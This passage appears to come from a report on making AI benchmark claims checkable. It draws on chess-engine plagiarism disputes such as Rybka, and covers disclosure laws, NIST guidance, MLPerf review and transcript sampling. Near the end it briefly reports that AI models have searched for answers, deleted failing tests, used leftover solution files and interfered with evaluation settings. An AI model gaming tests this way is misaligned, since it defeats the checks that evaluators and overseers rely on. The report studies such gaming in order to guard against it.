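A more sensitive approach compares the text of answers instead of marking them right or wrong. The test in *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) uses many answers to the same prompts from two sources. It measures how similar the answers are within each source and between the two, then shuffles the source labels to estimate how large a difference chance would produce. Of 31 services tested from companies that host Meta's open-weight Llama models, 11 gave answers measurably different from those of the published weights. The test can't show whether quantisation, a bug or a changed setting caused the difference, or whether the answers are worse.

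A closed model has no published weights to compare with, so testers have to save its answers from the first day and use those as the reference. They can also rerun a benchmark when they suspect the model has changed. In June 2025, OpenAI cut the price of o3 by 80%, and some users wondered whether it had substituted a weaker model. OpenAI said it was the same model running on more efficient software. ARC Prize repeated its tests and found no difference in performance. This doesn't rule out a small change, but it makes a large one on that kind of task unlikely.

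### What a snapshot guarantees

Developers offer snapshots, which are fixed versions with their own names, so that customers can avoid unexpected updates. A snapshot's name usually contains a date, as in o3-2025-04-16. A general name without a date may point to a newer version next month, so an evaluator who records only that name has much the same problem as the readers who saw "Rebel 7" on the Swedish list.

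The developer's promise normally covers the model, but not everything between the model and the user. Anthropic's bugs made answers worse without any new training, and a dated model name would not have protected a customer from them. A snapshot also doesn't determine the system prompt or tools in the company's own chat application, so a score measured through the API may not describe what people get in the application. Even the same version can give different answers from one run to the next.

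Developers also withdraw snapshots, and outsiders can then no longer repeat tests on them, just as nobody could retest Deep Blue on its old positions after IBM dismantled it. Models with downloadable weights are easier to retest because anyone can keep a copy. Two testers can confirm that they have the same file by comparing checksums, which are short codes that change if the file does. Testers still have to report the software and settings they used to run the model.

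An evaluator who tests an unreleased model should add the word "preview" to its name in both the text and the results table, and give the date, the inference budget and any special access to the model. The developer should state whether it intends to sell that exact version. If it later releases a model under a similar name, the evaluator should test the release under the same conditions and list it separately. Until then, a launch announcement can fairly present the preview's score as evidence of what the company has built, but not as the performance of a product customers will receive.

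## How were copied code and hidden origins found and judged?

Even when everyone knows which version of a program played, they may not know who wrote it. Chess programmers have long learned from each other, and some publish their full source code. Organisers had to decide how much borrowing to allow and how to detect any that entrants didn't disclose.

### The originality rule

The world championship's Tournament Rule 2, as it stood in 2010, required each program to be "the original work of the entering developers". Teams that used or adapted other people's game-playing code had to name the authors, or the source, on the entry form. The tournament director could take expert advice and exclude close derivatives, such as a program that played nearly all the same moves as another. Teams also had to show the director a listing of all their game-related code on demand.

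*Plagiarism in Game Programming Competitions*, by van den Herik, Plaat and colleagues, traces the rule to the first championships. The paper gives the organisers' side, since van den Herik directed the tournaments and Levy was a co-author. It describes how the ICGA excluded LION++ from the 2006 championship in Turin. The program's developers had credited Fabien Letouzey, who wrote the open-source program Fruit, in code comments but not on the entry form. Two computer scientists inspected LION++ independently, and both concluded that it wasn't original work. The ICGA accepted that the team had misunderstood the instructions and let them enter a later event with a different program.

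### List at Graz, 2003

Three years earlier, the ICGA had excluded Fritz Reul's program List without seeing its code. According to the official statement, reproduced in ChessBase's *ICGA disqualifies chess program 'List'* (2003), a participant complained on 23 November that List was based on Crafty, Hyatt's open-source program. The evidence was circumstantial and concerned two older, publicly available versions of List.

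Reul was in Germany, where he had a mathematics exam that week. He told the tournament committee that the two programs had no connection, but refused to show his code. The committee had already offered him several ways to deliver it. It then proposed that one of its members inspect the code the following week with Reul present, and gave him until 14:00 on 27 November to reply. When he didn't, the ICGA disqualified List and banned Reul until June 2006. It waited until that afternoon's round was over because List had already played three of the four leaders and was about to play the fourth, so removing it earlier could have affected the title.

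Excluding List was reasonable. Refusing an inspection doesn't prove copying, but the rule would be useless if an author could refuse and keep playing. Still, a ban of two and a half years was severe for somebody in the middle of an exam. Chess Programming Wiki reports that Reul was probably unaware of the rules and that the ICGA fully rehabilitated him in 2005. Game-AI Forum's final table still marks List as disqualified, so a reader who sees only the table would probably assume that Reul had copied.

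### How suspicion fell on Rybka

Fruit came second in the 2005 world championship. Letouzey released the source code of version 2.1 under the GPL, a licence that allows reuse on conditions such as keeping the copyright notices. About six months later, in December 2005, Vasik Rajlich released Rybka 1.0 Beta. He said at the time that he had gone through Fruit's code "forwards and backwards and took many things". Rybka shared second place in the 2006 championship and won the next four.

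Suspicions about Rybka first arose from another program, Strelka, which appeared in May 2007 and gave the same analysis as Rybka in many positions. Strelka's author said he had based it on Fruit. After he released the source code of a later version, Rajlich called that version a clone of Rybka 1.0 Beta. If both men were right, Rybka and Fruit had a lot in common.

The ICGA's board heard the rumours but did not act without a formal allegation. Letouzey, who had left computer chess, wrote in an open letter of 23 January 2011 that he had learned only the day before that people saw a connection between Strelka and Rybka. Doggers reports in *Rybka disqualified and banned from World Computer Chess Championships* that Levy published an article about cloned programs in February and announced an investigation panel a few days later. On 1 March, fourteen programmers, including Letouzey and several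 of Rajlich's competitors, asked the ICGA to act. They argued that it should treat later versions of Rybka as derivatives of Fruit too, "until proven otherwise".

### What the panel compared

The panel had no source code for Rybka, so its members disassembled the program files, translating the machine code back into readable instructions. Disassembly shows what a program does but does not recover the original source code.

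Some 2004 versions of Rybka, which Rajlich had entered in a privately run tournament, contained large amounts of Crafty's code. The panel found obsolete sections, tests that no longer served a purpose and some of Crafty's bugs. These leftovers are strong evidence of copying because they don't make a program play better, and two programmers are very unlikely to produce the same ones independently. But these versions were more than a year older than Rybka's first world championship entry.

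The comparison of Rybka with Fruit focused on the evaluation function, which scores a position by combining many weighted features, such as a bonus for a rook on an open file. The investigators scored how much pairs of engines overlapped on these features. Watkins, a mathematician at the University of Sydney and a panel member, reports in *A Critical Analysis of the Four Parts of Riis* that the overlap between Rybka and Fruit was 6 to 8 standard deviations above the average of about 30 comparisons. Watkins put the odds of this happening at random at less than one in a million.

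That calculation answers the wrong question. Rajlich said openly that he had studied Fruit, so nobody was claiming that the resemblance was a coincidence. A programmer who reads another program closely and reuses its ideas will also produce a large overlap. The more useful evidence concerned details that an idea doesn't dictate:

- Both engines used piece-square tables, which give each piece a bonus or penalty for the square it stands on. Watkins found that changing 17 or 18 numbers and 4 to 6 lines, out of about 50, made Fruit's code produce Rybka's tables. He challenged people to find an unrelated engine that needed so few changes, and nobody did.
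- Fruit contained some redundant instructions, and these reappeared in Rybka.
- The two programs laid out the entries in their hash tables in the same way, except that two groups of bytes had changed places.

Rybka's 2004 versions had none of the coding details that later versions shared with Fruit, which suggests that Rajlich rewrote much of the program after Fruit 2.1 came out.

The panel also cited a rise in Rybka's rating from about 2064 to 2919 in little more than a year. This is poor evidence because the first figure came from one tournament, so the two ratings probably belong to different pools. Even for the same version, Rybka 1.0 Beta, Watkins quotes 2773 from SSDF and close to 2900 from CCRL.

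### The verdict of June 2011

The ICGA invited 34 panel members to vote, and all 16 who did thought Rybka had broken the rules. The ICGA's executive then voted 5–0 to agree. *Rybka Disqualified and Banned from World Computer Chess Championships* (Levy, 2011) announced the penalties on 28 June. The ICGA disqualified Rajlich from the championships of 2006 to 2010, banned him for life and demanded that he return his trophies and prize money. It moved every other program up one place, so Zappa became champion for 2007 and Hiarcs for 2008. Junior, Shredder and Deep Sjeng shared the 2009 title, and Rondo and Thinker shared the 2010 title.

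Rajlich offered almost no defence. The forum thread *FIDE Rules on ICGA* includes a February 2011 email in which he told Levy that Rybka's source code was original, that he had used "lots of ideas from Fruit", and that the Rybka code in the document he had seen was "just someone's imagination". In May he told Levy that Rybka contained no game-playing code written by others, apart from standard exceptions.

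The case for annulling Rybka's last three titles was much less direct than the case for annulling its 2006 and 2007 results. The panel examined versions up to 2.3.2a. Larry Kaufman had rewritten the evaluation function for Rybka 3, released in August 2008, and even Watkins calls the new function markedly different from the earlier one, though other material from Fruit may have survived.

### Shared ideas or copied work?

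Søren Riis, a computer scientist at Queen Mary University of London and a moderator of the Rybka forum, defended Rajlich in a four-part article for ChessBase. He argued that programs that implement similar concepts will contain similar code even without copying. In his view, Rybka used ideas and algorithms learned from Fruit, as all chess programmers use each other's ideas. In *A Gross Miscarriage of Justice in Computer Chess (part two)*, he argued that the whole top tier had learned from Fruit. Just six months after Fruit's code came out, even Hiarcs, which usually improved slowly, made its biggest gain in twelve years.

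Watkins answered that Hiarcs 10 had been in development for more than two years and was the first version its programmer had worked on full-time. He also disputed that a concept leads to only one piece of code. Riis's example was the bonus for a rook on the seventh rank. Some engines always give it, others give it only if the enemy king is on the eighth rank or an enemy pawn is on the seventh, and some add more for two rooks. With 20 to 40 such features, programmers have a lot of room to differ. Watkins argued that an "idea" described so precisely that only one implementation fits is no longer just an idea.

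Riis was right that nobody had shown that Rajlich pasted Fruit's source code into his program, and disassembly could hardly have shown it. But Rule 2 also covered code "derived from" other people's work. The redundant instructions and the hash table layout are hard to explain as general chess knowledge, so the panel had good grounds to conclude that the early versions derived from Fruit and that Rajlich should have declared this.

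The rule was less clear than the ICGA suggested. ChessBase asked Levy whether an entrant had to declare six copied lines, or 24, or 200. He declined to set a number and said reasonable people could judge how much was too much. Levy also said naming Fruit wouldn't have been enough because Rajlich would have needed Letouzey's permission, although Rule 2 didn't mention permission. The ICGA admitted two programs based on Fruit with Letouzey's approval, GridChess in 2007 and Cluster Toga in 2008.

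Years after the verdict, Hyatt gave a more usable definition in *FIDE Rules on ICGA*, one that an entrant could have followed in 2006. Under it, apart from a few permitted pieces such as code for endgame tablebases, entrants must not copy code directly, write their own version with another program open as a template, or translate a program into a new language or board representation.

### Complaints about the procedure

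Almost four years passed between Strelka's appearance and the investigation, and Rybka won all four of its titles in that time. The delay made the facts harder to establish because, according to Watkins, Rajlich had discarded the early source code by then. The tournament director could have demanded a listing of the code at any of the five championships.

Rajlich's supporters objected most strongly to who had investigated and voted. Hyatt, who wrote Crafty, was one of the three members of the secretariat, which ran the investigation and wrote the report. The programmers' letter had also named him as a source of evidence against Rybka. Another member, Harvey Williamson, belonged to the team behind Hiarcs, which received the 2008 title. Chris Whittington, a programmer who supported Rajlich, alleged that the programmers of Hiarcs and Shredder had voted too. The ICGA kept the votes confidential.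 Levy said that at most three active competitors had voted, that none of them had been active in the discussions, and that the other voters were also unanimous.

Levy's defence was that very few people understand chess programs well enough to judge such a case. He added that he had written to Rajlich six times between February and June, and that Rajlich could have joined the panel or sent his own experts. Rajlich weakened his position by staying away. Still, competitors can supply evidence without helping to run the inquiry or write its report. The ICGA had done this in Turin, where it chose two academics to inspect LION++.

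The rules also set no penalty in advance. The panel's charter allowed annulled titles and bans of any length, but the ICGA wrote it in 2011, after all five championships. The executive debated banning Rajlich for ten years or for life, and a majority chose life. Watkins reports that somebody had suggested listing the winners as Fruit/Rybka and Letouzey/Rajlich. The ICGA thought this unworkable because Rajlich didn't want to deal with it. For the early versions, joint credit would have been more accurate than removing Rybka, since Watkins agrees that parts of the program were original.

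### What FIDE decided

Rajlich and Whittington complained to FIDE's Ethics Commission in 2012. According to a forum message quoted in the blog post *The Rybka* (2015), the commission decided the case in 2014 and delivered its ruling in 2015. The parties could quote from the ruling but not publish all of it, so outsiders have had to rely on the extracts each side chose.

The commission found that the ICGA had broken FIDE's code of ethics by banning Rajlich for life "in absence of a clear statutory basis and without sufficient procedural guarantees". It gave the ICGA a warning and invited it to change its statutes. According to an extract that Williamson posted in *FIDE Ethics Commission ruling on ICGA/Rybka complaint*, the commission found no evidence that the ICGA's executive committee had acted with bias, and dismissed that part of the complaint.

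The commission did not review whether Rajlich had broken Rule 2, because it considered the ICGA solely responsible for interpreting a tournament rule, with no appeal to FIDE. The ruling therefore left the disqualification and the annulled titles in place without confirming that they were justified.

Later in the *FIDE Ethics Commission ruling on ICGA/Rybka complaint* thread, Hyatt interpreted the ruling to mean that FIDE's three-year limit applied because the ICGA had not written down a longer ban, and that a lifetime ban would be acceptable once it had. His reading leaves out the criticism about procedural guarantees, which a list of penalties wouldn't address. The finding on bias concerned only the executive committee, which had made the decision, and not the secretariat or the panel.

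### Counting matching moves

A similarity test doesn't need source code. Testers give two programs the same positions and calculate

similarity = positions where both choose the same move / all positions

CSVN, the Dutch computer chess federation, asked its entrants to run such a test on 10,000 positions. The organisers had chosen positions without deep tactics and with several good moves, because any two strong programs will find the same forced mate. Each program got one second per position, with its opening book and parallel search switched off. Otherwise, the program and its settings had to be the same as in the tournament. If an author changed the program during the event, the arbiter could order a new test.

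Suppose two programs agree on 5,500 of the 10,000 moves. With so many positions, the margin of error on that 55% is only about one percentage point. It is harder to know how often unrelated programs agree. A tournament with 20 entrants also has 190 pairs to compare. If the threshold for suspicion wrongly flags 1% of unrelated pairs, the organisers should expect about two false alarms.

One analysis placed Fritz 11 so close to Rybka that people called it a clone, but Watkins reports that an examination of the code appears to have cleared Fritz. One theory is that its programmers had legitimately tuned their evaluation function to match Rybka's moves. Tests can also miss copying. Rybka 1.0 and Fruit 2.1 agreed more often than the average pair of engines, but not strikingly so, and an analysis of the results did not group them together. A programmer who copies only a quarter of another program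 may escape detection.

Another weakness of CSVN's version was that authors ran the test themselves and sent in the moves. A dishonest author could change the moves unless the organisers repeated the test with the actual program.

Similarity tests are therefore best used to choose which programs to inspect. In cases of human cheating, FIDE's Ethics Commission likewise wanted statistics to guide investigations, and it rejected a proposal to let them serve as the only evidence in some cases (FIDE, 2014).

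### The rules after Rybka

The Week in Chess' *Rybka banned by International Games Federation* raised the question of whether new programs should have to be written entirely from scratch. From 2013, the ICGA let entrants include other people's code and data if they had a legal right to use them and named the sources. The tournament director could exclude an undeclared derivative if it was close enough to the original to amount to unfair competition.

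The 2019 rules, reproduced on the Chessprogramming wiki, keep this wording. The director may submit a program for similarity testing or send its source code to experts, under a promise of confidentiality. Developers must keep their source code for at least a year after the event. The ICGA also asked entrants to explain any use of neural networks.

With these changes, the director no longer had to rely on disassembly, and an honest entrant knew that borrowing was possible. But a year is short, given that the complaint in the Rybka affair concerned events up to five years old. The fourteen programmers had proposed that entrants deposit the exact program they played with, so that others could examine it later. That would have been safer than trusting a suspect to keep the evidence. The director also still had to judge what counted as "unfair competition".

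TCEC relied much more on the organisers' discretion. Birchfield quoted the complete rules for Season 20 and a cup event in *TCEC has no rules regarding engine uniqueness or data training*. The season's organisers invited the engines, which needed a rating above 3000. Neither set of rules required engines to be unique or restricted their training data. TCEC had issued guidelines on neural networks for the cup, but Birchfield considered them non-binding. Organisers who send the invitations can leave out an obvious clone without a formal hearing. But authors can't tell in advance how much they may borrow, and spectators don't learn which engines share code or training data.

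### Where an AI model comes from

AI companies often start from a model that another company has released, because training one from scratch is expensive. In March 2026 Cursor, which makes a programming tool, launched a coding model called Composer 2 without naming its base. A user found an identifier that pointed to Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Cursor confirmed this and said about a quarter of the computing behind the final model had gone into the base, and the rest into its own training. A co-founder called the omission a mistake. Moonshot said Cursor had used the model under an authorised commercial arrangement. Under the ICGA's later rule, Cursor could have entered Composer 2 but would have broken the requirement to name its source.

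A company can also train a model on the answers of a rival's model, a method called distillation, which needs no access to the rival's weights. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had seen signs that the Chinese company DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's models, but it didn't publish evidence that outsiders could check. In the version of its R1 paper that *Nature* published that September, DeepSeek denied deliberately distilling OpenAI's models but acknowledged that the web pages in its training data included many answers those models had generated. As with Fritz 11 and Rybka, similar outputs alone can't settle such a dispute, because they can arise in several ways, some innocent and some not.

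A model's origin matters even when the borrowing is legal. If two models built on the same base both beat a third, readers may count two independent successes when much of the credit belongs to the shared base. The two may also share the base's errors, so their agreement on an answer is weaker evidence than it seems. Contamination in the base could inflate both scores. To measure what a developer added, an evaluator has to know which base the developer used and test it and the new model under the same conditions.

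## What must AI developers disclose today, and who can check it?

The director of a world chess championship could demand an entrant's source code and exclude a team that refused to show it. Nobody has that kind of authority over most published AI scores. A company can test its own model, choose the settings and announce the result without disclosing those settings. The European Union and California now require developers to disclose some of their testing, and New York will do so from January 2027. All three laws are meant to prevent serious harm, so they barely apply to the coding and mathematics scores that companies advertise.

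### What the three laws require

| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforceable from | 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| What the public gets | A summary of the safety report, where systemic risk makes it necessary | A transparency report for each new model, with risk assessment results from large developers | Safety protocols and transparency reports |
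| What officials get | The full safety report, before release | Confidential summaries of risks from internal use | Reports of safety incidents |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation |

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four duties for these developers: evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model secure. They must also describe their evaluation methods and results in a technical file that the European Commission's AI Office can request.

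The Act leaves most of the detail to a Code of Practice, which companies can choose to sign. According to the law firm BCLP's guide, *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories must send the AI Office a safety report before they put a model on the market. The Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) often calls for methods that are at least state of the art. The report must include random samples of inputs and outputs from the model's evaluations, so officials can read some of the answers instead of relying on an average score. CSET notes that signatories get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than companies that prove their compliance in other ways.

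The public sees much less. Signatories publish a summary only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove commercially sensitive material. An outsider who doubts a score therefore depends on the AI Office to pursue the matter. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the Commission could not demand information, obtain access to models or order recalls until August 2026. Its fines could reach 3% of a company's turnover. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, that is $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation.

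California relies more on publication. Under SB 53, a developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The law firm ZwillGen says every report gives basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Developers with annual revenues above $500 million must also summarise their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, and say whether outside evaluators took part. A system card, the long document that many developers already published with a new model, can satisfy these requirements. The law therefore stops a large company from skipping the document when in a hurry, but it does little to standardise the contents.

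Large developers also send California's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from using their models internally. *SB 53* exempts these summaries from public records requests and leaves enforcement to the Attorney General. A California Assembly analysis shows that lawmakers softened the bill before passing it. They exempted false or misleading statements made in good faith and with reasonable grounds, and they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million. BillTrack50, a site that tracks legislation, gives the final maximum as $1 million.

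SB 53 bans false statements only about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it, so it would not have covered xAI's chart for Grok 3 or the Chatbot Arena rating that Meta advertised for Llama 4. General laws against deceptive advertising might apply, but a prosecutor would have to show that a chart with a footnote misled customers.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that amendments signed in March brought the act closer to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives the new cap on penalties. The amended law also lets the state's Department of Financial Services write detailed rules, so the department might be able to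 specify what an evaluation report must contain without waiting for another bill.

### American guidance and unpublished tests

NIST, the US standards institute, publishes voluntary guidance for developers. Its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft in January 2026 for tests that software marks. The draft covers choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the result. It recommends that evaluators share test details and qualify their claims, and it describes releasing transcripts, the full records of a model's work, as an emerging practice.

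Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) objects that the draft treats repeated runs mainly as a choice between cost and precision. The researchers, who had evaluated 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs with five runs per task, wanted repetition to be a basic requirement. Repeated runs can reveal differences between agents with the same average score. Suppose one agent always solves the same 70 tasks out of 100, while another has a 70% chance of solving each task on each run. Over five runs, the first agent solves 70 tasks every time, but the second solves only about 17 every time, on average (0.7^5 ≈ 17%). A company could give a person the 30 tasks the first agent fails, but it wouldn't know which of the second agent's answers to check.

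The researchers also used transcripts from a customer service benchmark to find something the final scores alone could not have shown, which is that incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violations for all the models.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes including those of the US, the UK and the EU, finished its own guidance in July. *Best Practice* (2026) recommends that evaluators always judge different models' answers by the same criteria. They can vary the prompts and settings to find out what each model can do at its best. This distinction would have helped in the argument over ARC Prize's harnesses, where people used one score both to compare models under the same prompts and settings and to judge what each could do at its best.

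The guidance also tells evaluators not to adjust their prompts on the questions that produce the final score. As a rule of thumb, it suggests using 70–80% of a benchmark for tuning and keeping 20–30% for the final test. Testing on fewer tasks makes the score less precise. If 100 tasks from a 500-task benchmark are kept for the final test, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, compared with 3.5 for all 500. The guidance notes that the number of tasks matters more than the share.

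Evaluators should also keep complete logs and record the model's version and provider, the test code and all settings. To catch a badly configured server, the document recommends comparing early results with the developer's published score and investigating large differences. This is sensible, but it can bias independent scores towards the developer's, because testers probably look harder for mistakes when their score is low than when it matches the published one.

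NIST has continued to issue drafts. In August it proposed *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a method for designing assessments around an organisation's own needs. On 24 November it published *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), seeking comments on a draft about measuring how much AI improves what people can do. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, NIST has also started a programme that tests models on data their developers haven't seen, beginning with models that handle images and text.

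NIST's AI centre has become much less open about its own tests. Hsiao's *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (2026) relayed a report in June that the administration had told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of leading models. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) confirmed that the centre had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader. The centre, now named the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is part of the Commerce Department, but the White House had asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

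The White House also finished a voluntary framework for testing models before release. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that only selected companies would know the details. Sources told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". After a freedom-of-information lawsuit, the administration declined to release key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

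There are good reasons to keep some test questions secret, especially in weapons-related fields. But if the rules are hidden too, outsiders can't tell whether two companies took the same test. Taylor (2026) argues in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* for public safety benchmarks that people can interpret. Taylor founded the centre and now runs an AI company, so he may have a commercial interest, but his argument doesn't depend on his position.

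### STREAM's reporting checklist

STREAM, a voluntary standard from August 2025, comes closer to specifying what a useful report contains. It covers chemical and biological benchmarks and includes a three-page template for developers. It draws on consultation with 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies.

Under the standard, a developer should explain how a test relates to a realistic threat, how its authors built and graded it, and how the evaluator got the model to perform well. The developer should also report the model's results, compare them with human performance, and explain how they led to its conclusion, including which results would have changed that conclusion. Without this explanation, a company can call a low score reassuring and dismiss a high score as unrepresentative.

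STREAM works well as a checklist because outsiders can see which items a report leaves out. But a developer can complete every item and still have made a mistake in the test, since the standard covers reporting and doesn't give anyone access to the model. STREAM is also voluntary. In 2025, three developers reported results on the same virology test, and two of them did so without labelled confidence intervals.

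### MLPerf's review by competitors

Makers of AI hardware accept much stricter rules. MLPerf, a set of benchmarks run by the industry consortium MLCommons, measures how fast computers train and run AI models. Each training test measures the time it takes to train a model to a set level of quality.

MLPerf entrants choose between two divisions. The closed division prescribes the model, the data and most of the training method, so the results mainly compare hardware and the software that drives it. In the open division, entrants can change the model or the method. A uniform class in computer chess did the reverse of the closed division by holding the computer constant and letting the programs differ.

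Entrants submit their code and logs along with their times, and MLCommons publishes them. Training times vary by chance, so entrants run each training test several times. The official result is the average after the fastest and slowest runs are dropped. If five runs take 20, 21, 22, 23 and 30 minutes, the result is 22 minutes, and the entrant can't report the 20-minute run instead.

In MLPerf, competitors examine each other's submissions before publication and can raise objections. Like the opposing operator at a chess board, they understand the technology and have a strong motive to find mistakes. The ICGA also relied on competitors in the Rybka case, but it set up its panel after the disputed championships, whereas MLPerf's entrants know in advance who will review their work. During the review, entrants can adopt some of each other's tuning settings, which reduces the advantage of a company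 that can afford a long search for good ones. For tests of how fast models run, auditors also examine selected entries in more detail.

Competitors can still miss problems when they review each other's results. SPEC, an older consortium with a similar review process, publishes benchmarks for ordinary processors. In early 2024 it marked more than 2,600 published results for computers with Intel processors as non-compliant. Intel's compiler, the program that turns source code into instructions for the processor, contained an optimisation that relied on prior knowledge of one test program and had little use elsewhere. This was close to a killer book. SPEC could correct the record because it had kept enough information about each result to identify those that had used the affected compiler.

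AI developers can't copy MLPerf completely, because their models are the product and they keep the weights private. But they could publish the prompts, retry rules and scoring code. Competitors could then find an unfair setting before a chart reached the public. However, competitors may agree to overlook a practice that suits them all.

### One headline score, line by line

GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% score on ARC-AGI-3 is unusually well documented, because ARC Prize ran the test itself and published the cost and harness. Several questions about the score still remain.

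| Part of the result | What a reader can learn | What a reader still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Version | GPT-6 Astra at high effort, tested when OpenAI released it in September 2026 | Evidence that customers still get the same model |
| Budget | $18,817 at retail prices | The amount of computation behind the price |
| Attempts | One run | Repeated runs at the same setting |
| Harness | The Provider Adapter, with OpenAI's features for keeping reasoning and shortening conversations | Details of how those features work on OpenAI's servers |
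| Grader | The rules of each game determine the score | The unpublished games, to replay the run |
| Error margin | Scores at five other effort levels give a rough idea | A margin calculated from repeated runs |

The headline score in the last row is the best of six runs in the same harness. Raising effort above the high level didn't improve the score, so luck may explain part of the result. The five levels from low to max average 98.7%, 1.2 points below the headline score. That gap makes little practical difference here, but choosing the best of six runs on a noisier benchmark could add several points.

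A reader who saw only the headline would also miss the much lower score in ARC Prize's Standard harness. Both scores are public, so the problem is how people quote them. Developers often publish less information with their own scores, as *Evaluation Cards* found in its search for their test settings.

### Who pays and who may publish

Who tests a model matters as much as the list of settings. Five kinds of organisation check AI models, and they differ in what they can see and what they are free to say.

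| Checker | Who usually pays | Access to the model | Who decides what to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The developer | Everything, including unreleased versions | The developer |
| Benchmark's owner | Grants, sponsors or customers, sometimes with free credits from developers | The public version, sometimes an early one | The owner, within any contract |
| Evaluator hired by a developer | The developer | Whatever the contract allows | Depends on the contract |
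| Independent list | Volunteers, readers or customers | Usually the version on sale | The list's organisers |
| Regulator | Taxpayers | Whatever the law or an agreement allows | Officials, within confidentiality rules |

SSDF's ban on testers with a commercial interest would, if applied to AI, exclude every score a developer measured on its own model. It would also exclude some benchmarks with official backing. In October, FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported on DualChem, a test meant to help government agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry. DualChem's publisher, Scale AI, sells services to AI developers, and Meta bought 49% of the company in 2025. SSDF wouldn't have accepted test results from such a firm, though this doesn't make the benchmark wrong.

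A complete ban would go too far for AI, because often only the developer can test a model months before release or without its safeguards, and those tests matter most for safety. Even with its rule, SSDF wasn't fully independent, because manufacturers still supplied the programs it tested, including the special version of Fritz 5.

Control over access can weaken an evaluator in the same way. An evaluator may worry that harsh criticism will lose it early access to a company's next model, even if no contract forbids criticism. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) notes that leading companies have promised to let outside evaluators into their operations, and raises the question of how to make the results useful. Giving evaluators the right to publish is part of the answer. Epoch AI's original contract for FrontierMath prevented it from naming OpenAI as its sponsor without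 permission, so readers couldn't take the funding into account.

The EU's Code has fairly good rules for independent evaluation, at least as written. Signatories normally have to use qualified independent evaluators, with exceptions for models that are similar to safer ones and for companies that search properly but can't find any evaluators. When a developer includes an evaluator's findings in its safety report, the evaluator should keep control over their publication, subject to existing confidentiality agreements. Developers could therefore block publication by insisting on strict agreements before they grant access.

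An independent list, by contrast, can usually publish what it likes, but it has to test the same service as everybody else and can't inspect the servers. A regulator may have legal access to both the model and its records, but CAISI's recent history shows that a government can stop publishing for reasons unrelated to the quality of the tests. No kind of checker has both full access and complete freedom to publish, so agreement between a developer's score and an independent one is stronger evidence than either score alone.

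### What a chess game record allows

Readers can check a chess tester's arithmetic by replaying the games. Most game records use PGN, a plain text format. A few lines at the top give the event, site, date, round, players and result, and the moves follow. A long game fits in about a kilobyte.

Anyone can load such a file into a chess program, confirm that every move was legal and see whether the final position supports the result. CCRL offers its games for download, so a reader can recount an engine's points, look for duplicated games and recalculate the ratings. TCEC's records also include each engine's evaluation, search depth and thinking time. Anyone with the engine can give it the same position and see whether it chooses the same move. This works best with one processor thread and a fixed amount of calculation. On many threads, small timing differences can change the move, so a mismatch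 proves little.

A game record can't prove what hardware an engine used, who wrote it or whether an operator interfered. In the Graz game between Shredder and Jonny, for example, everyone agreed on the moves, but the dispute was about a message on the screen and a conversation in the hall. The record was still valuable because it limited the dispute to those facts.

The nearest equivalent for an AI model is a transcript with the question, the model's answer, its use of tools and the grader's decision. Readers can use it to recalculate the score, find faulty questions and spot copied solutions. The network of government institutes warns that models have searched for answers online, deleted failing tests and used solution files left in the test environment. In 2026, AI agents also interfered with evaluation settings, so testers have to protect the logs and scoring code from the model they are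 testing.

Publishing every transcript creates problems that chess organisers largely avoid. TCEC can choose another opening next season after a published game reveals one, but a published FrontierMath transcript reveals a problem that a mathematician may have spent weeks writing. In chemistry and biology, a correct answer may be dangerous to publish. Developers also tend to hide a model's raw reasoning, partly because competitors could train on it.

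A random sample of transcripts is a reasonable compromise if an outside checker can read it confidentially. Suppose a model passed 400 tasks and the grader was wrong about 10% of those passes. A checker who read 50 randomly chosen transcripts would almost certainly see at least one error, since the chance of drawing none is roughly 0.9^50, or 0.5%. If only 1% of the passes were wrong, the chance of drawing none would be about 60%. The checker has to draw the sample, because a developer could leave out embarrassing transcripts.

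## Which rules would make claims about AI models comparable and checkable?

Readers can use a random sample of transcripts to find a faulty grader, but not to find out whether two companies tested their models under similar conditions. Rules for AI scores have to make them both checkable and comparable. Scores are comparable if the difference between them comes from the models rather than from the budget, the harness, the grader or luck. A claim is checkable if an outsider could discover that it is false.

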